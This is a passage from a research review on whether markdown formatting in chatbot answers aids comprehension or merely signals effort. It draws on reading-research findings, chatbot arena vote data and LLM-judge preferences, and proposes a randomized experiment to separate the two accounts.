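Research on titles suggests that some chatbot headers do very little. Lorch describes experiments with deliberately obscure passages, such as an account of washing clothes that never names the activity. People remembered more if they saw a title before reading, but a title shown afterwards didn't help, so the title must have helped them interpret the passage. When the text was clear, titles had little or no effect on how much people remembered. Someone who has just asked how to keep basil fresh gains nothing from the header "Keeping basil fresh". Subheadings are more useful in a long answer, and the median answer in the French votes that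 Zilinskas and colleagues analysed was 691 tokens.

It is also unclear whether signals help beginners most, which matters because people often ask chatbots about things they don't know. Schneider and colleagues found no reliable difference between people with little prior knowledge, for whom the effect on memory was 0.42, and people with more, for whom it was 0.67. But a meta-analysis summarised in Richter's *Code for meta-analysis* (2019) found that signals were most useful to people with little prior knowledge. Its average effect was a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a g of about 0.35. It covered signals that connect text to pictures, which are less like markdown.

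In *Effects of headings on text recall and summarization*, Lorch and Lorch also found that headings improved recall of unfamiliar topics but not of familiar ones. Schneider and colleagues may have missed such a pattern because they grouped people by whether they scored above half on a test of prior knowledge, and some tests were presumably harder than others.

### Emphasis can redirect attention without adding to it

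Signals reliably improve memory for the material they mark, but Lorch reports that memory for the rest is often unchanged. Sometimes readers seem to remember more of the marked material and less of the rest. In two experiments with 139 college students, Lorch and Lorch (1996), in *Effects of Organizational Signals on Free Recall of Expository Text*, found that signals often changed what people recalled but not how much. That is useful when the marked points are the important ones.

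Lorch compares the effect of signals with a finding from memory experiments that people remember an item better if it stands out from the rest of a list. If bold text works this way, it should become less useful as an answer uses more of it. Caoui found that the average Arena answer in 2025 had about 18 bold phrases. That many may still make an answer look thorough, but they are unlikely to direct a reader to the two or three most important points.

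Bullets may hurt understanding in a different way. When a model turns prose into a list, it may drop words such as "because" and "therefore". Lorch does not count these words as signals, since they carry part of the meaning and a writer can't simply delete them. The plain basil answer says that the herb keeps better on the counter *because* the fridge blackens its leaves. A list with separate bullets for "keep on the counter" and "cold turns leaves black" would leave the reader to make the connection. This would matter most for arguments and explanations of causes. The worry is reasonable, but nobody seems to have tested it experimentally on chatbot answers.

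### Comprehension of chatbot answers

No published experiment seems to have given people the same chatbot answer in markdown and in prose and then tested their understanding. Some researchers assume that markdown helps. *MDEval* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states that good markdown reduces cognitive load, but its participants only chose which of two answers they preferred.

*User Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (2025) uses the number of headings, bullets, numbered points and bold phrases as a measure of readability and clarity. The average ChatGPT answer in the study had about 2.6 headings, 6.8 bullets and 10.6 bold phrases. One conversation averaged 104 formatting elements per answer, and by this measure its answers would count as the clearest, whether or not readers understood them better.

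The nearest experiment used coloured highlights. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to mark the key facts in a question and the places where the answer used them, then removed the highlights to make plain versions with the same wording. The 63 participants, all students, saw either highlighted or plain answers to arithmetic and reading questions and had up to two minutes to decide whether each was correct. Half of the answers were wrong.

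| | Plain | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted | 79% | 84% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 28% | 45% |

Highlights made people faster but more trusting. If the two groups were about the same size, the small gain on correct answers could easily be chance, but the much larger loss on wrong answers probably isn't. Taking the figures at face value, highlights would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right more than about 75% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would help in practice because models are right more often than not, but people check answers mainly to catch errors, and highlights made them worse at catching errors.

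The highlights may have misled people by making the answers look well supported, as an effort signal would. Or they may have acted as a reading cue that drew attention to the wrong place, since a reader who sees that every highlighted fact matches the question may miss a mistake in the reasoning that connects those facts. Ordinary bold text could do the same if it marked the conclusions of a wrong answer, though these highlights were more elaborate than anything in markdown.

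Two studies of other kinds of presentation found that people liked a format more without understanding the content better. *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (Méndez and Such, 2026) compared plain privacy policies with several alternatives in an online study of 454 participants. One alternative explained the policy through animations as people scrolled. People found it clearer, more engaging and less tiring than the plain text, but they answered comprehension questions about as accurately with either version.

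*Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) compared AI output in a chat window with AI output in the margins of a document. Seventeen of the 26 participants ranked the margin notes first, but comprehension and time did not differ significantly. A study that small could have missed a modest difference.

These preferences may be reasonable, since a less tiring text is an improvement even if readers do equally well on a quiz. But the two studies show that people can find a format clearer or easier without understanding more, so readers' feeling that a formatted answer is clear is only weak evidence that the formatting helped them understand it.

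### Evidence that people reward apparent effort

*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews several experiments in which people valued something more because it seemed to have taken work. People rated a poem or painting more highly when told that it had taken longer to make. Users of a simulated travel website valued it more when they watched it search than when it returned identical results instantly.

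Their own study found that presentation had a large effect even when AI answers had identical wording. To save money, Compar:IA began storing answers in March 2026. When a visitor typed a question that a model had already answered, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared gradually, or showed a stored one, which usually appeared in under a second.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that stored answers, which appear all at once, were about 26 percentage points less likely to win a vote than new answers to the same question, which appear gradually. They also found 265 answers that had received votes both ways. With identical text and formatting, these answers won 57% of the time when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters were more likely to call them superficial (by 12 points) and incorrect (by 7 points) when they appeared at once.

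This doesn't show that voters read bold text as a sign of effort. The stored answers were often replies to short, frequently repeated questions, such as what the capital of France is, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng can't tell whether voters inferred effort or found text that appeared gradually easier to follow. They also found that voters didn't detectably favor answers that appeared slowly because a provider was busy, which counts against Scale AI's suggestion that voters take a longer wait as a sign of more thought.

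The result is more useful as a warning about the reasons people give. If voters call one answer incorrect because of how it looked on screen, they may well call another thorough because of its headers, so asking them to explain their choices won't show whether the formatting helped them.

### What each account predicts

The two accounts make different predictions in at least four situations.

| Situation | If formatting is a reading cue | If formatting is an effort signal |
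|---|---|---|
| A quiz after reading | Better scores or faster answers | No improvement |
| Different tasks | More preference for formatting in long or complex answers | More preference wherever people expect a careful answer to be formatted |
| Readers who can check the answer | Formatting still helps, and may make mistakes easier to find | Formatting matters less, because readers can judge the quality directly |
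| LLM judges that receive plain symbols | No visual benefit, so any preference must come from training or from the symbols themselves | A preference is likely if markdown went with careful writing in the training data |

Quizzing readers is the most direct test of whether formatting helps them understand, but that evidence is missing for markdown. Comparisons between tasks are easier to find but harder to interpret. In French votes, bold text won for explanations but not clearly for translations, which is what we would expect if it helped people read. But a translation full of bold phrases wouldn't look careful either, so the same pattern could appear if bold text only made answers look careful.

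Several LLM judges preferred markdown most strongly in mathematics, where signals had almost no effect on learning in Schneider and colleagues' analysis (0.08 for memory and −0.03 for applying the material). If the same holds for people reading AI answers, these judges favour formatting most in a subject where it helps readers least. However, the learning result comes from only nine comparisons, and Schneider and colleagues suggest that mathematics lessons contain little text to mark.

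Readers who can check an answer seem to rely less on its appearance. LLM judges that could solve school maths problems rarely accepted a polished wrong solution. This fits the idea that formatting signals effort, though the judges may just have been good at arithmetic. The highlighting experiment contradicts the idea that emphasis makes errors easier to find, at least when the model that made the error also chose what to emphasise. Bold text won fewer votes after longer conversations, which is consistent with formatting either helping readers understand or only signalling effort.

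LLM judges don't see larger headings or heavier type, so their preference can't come from the visual benefits that reading research describes. More likely, they have learned to associate markdown with quality, which could also explain why the Gemini models chose markdown more often than Soumik's two readers did. The symbols may still help a model process text. Nguyen and colleagues found that prompting models to put tags around key facts raised their accuracy by two to three percentage points on most kinds of task. But the models wrote the tags themselves and also repeated the question, so this is weak evidence of how bold text affects a model judging someone else's answer.

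### An experiment that could separate the accounts

Both accounts predict the same votes, so collecting more of them would measure the preference more precisely without explaining it.

Researchers could settle much of the question by randomly formatting fixed content and collecting both votes and test scores. They would start with a set of chatbot answers on varied subjects and make three versions of each, with identical wording:

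- plain paragraphs
- the same paragraphs with the most important points in bold
- the same paragraphs with an equal amount of bold on minor details.

The third version should look about as careful as the second, but it is a poor guide to the content. Studies of reading have used a similar comparison. In *Typographic Cueing on Screen*, Dyson and Gregory put either main facts or incidental details in red, then gave readers multiple-choice questions.

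Each participant would read one randomly chosen version of an answer, with no instruction to notice the formatting, and then take a short quiz. The quiz should cover the main points, the minor details and at least one conclusion that depends on connecting two parts of the text, because emphasis may improve one kind of score and lower another. Researchers would also record reading time and plant mistakes in some answers to see who notices them. To collect votes, they would show the same participants two versions of other answers side by side, so that nobody takes a quiz on a text they have already read twice.

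If bold text mainly helps people read, readers should score higher on the quiz or read faster when the main points are in bold, and that version should win more votes than the one with bold details. If bold text mainly signals effort, both bold versions should beat the plain one by about the same margin in votes, without improving quiz scores. Results in between would show roughly how much each effect contributes to the preference.

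Another comparison could test the effort explanation more directly. Chen, Zhu and Zheng propose telling half of the readers that software controls how fast an answer appears, regardless of how much work the model did. A formatting study could tell half of the voters that a program added the bold text automatically. Voters who would otherwise take the bold text as a sign of care should then value it less, but the answer should be just as easy to read.

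The comprehension part would need about 145 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.33, the average that Schneider and colleagues found for applying material to new problems. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take about 390 per version. The same design would work for headers and lists, but researchers would have to write those versions more carefully, since a header adds words and a list can remove the words that connect its points.
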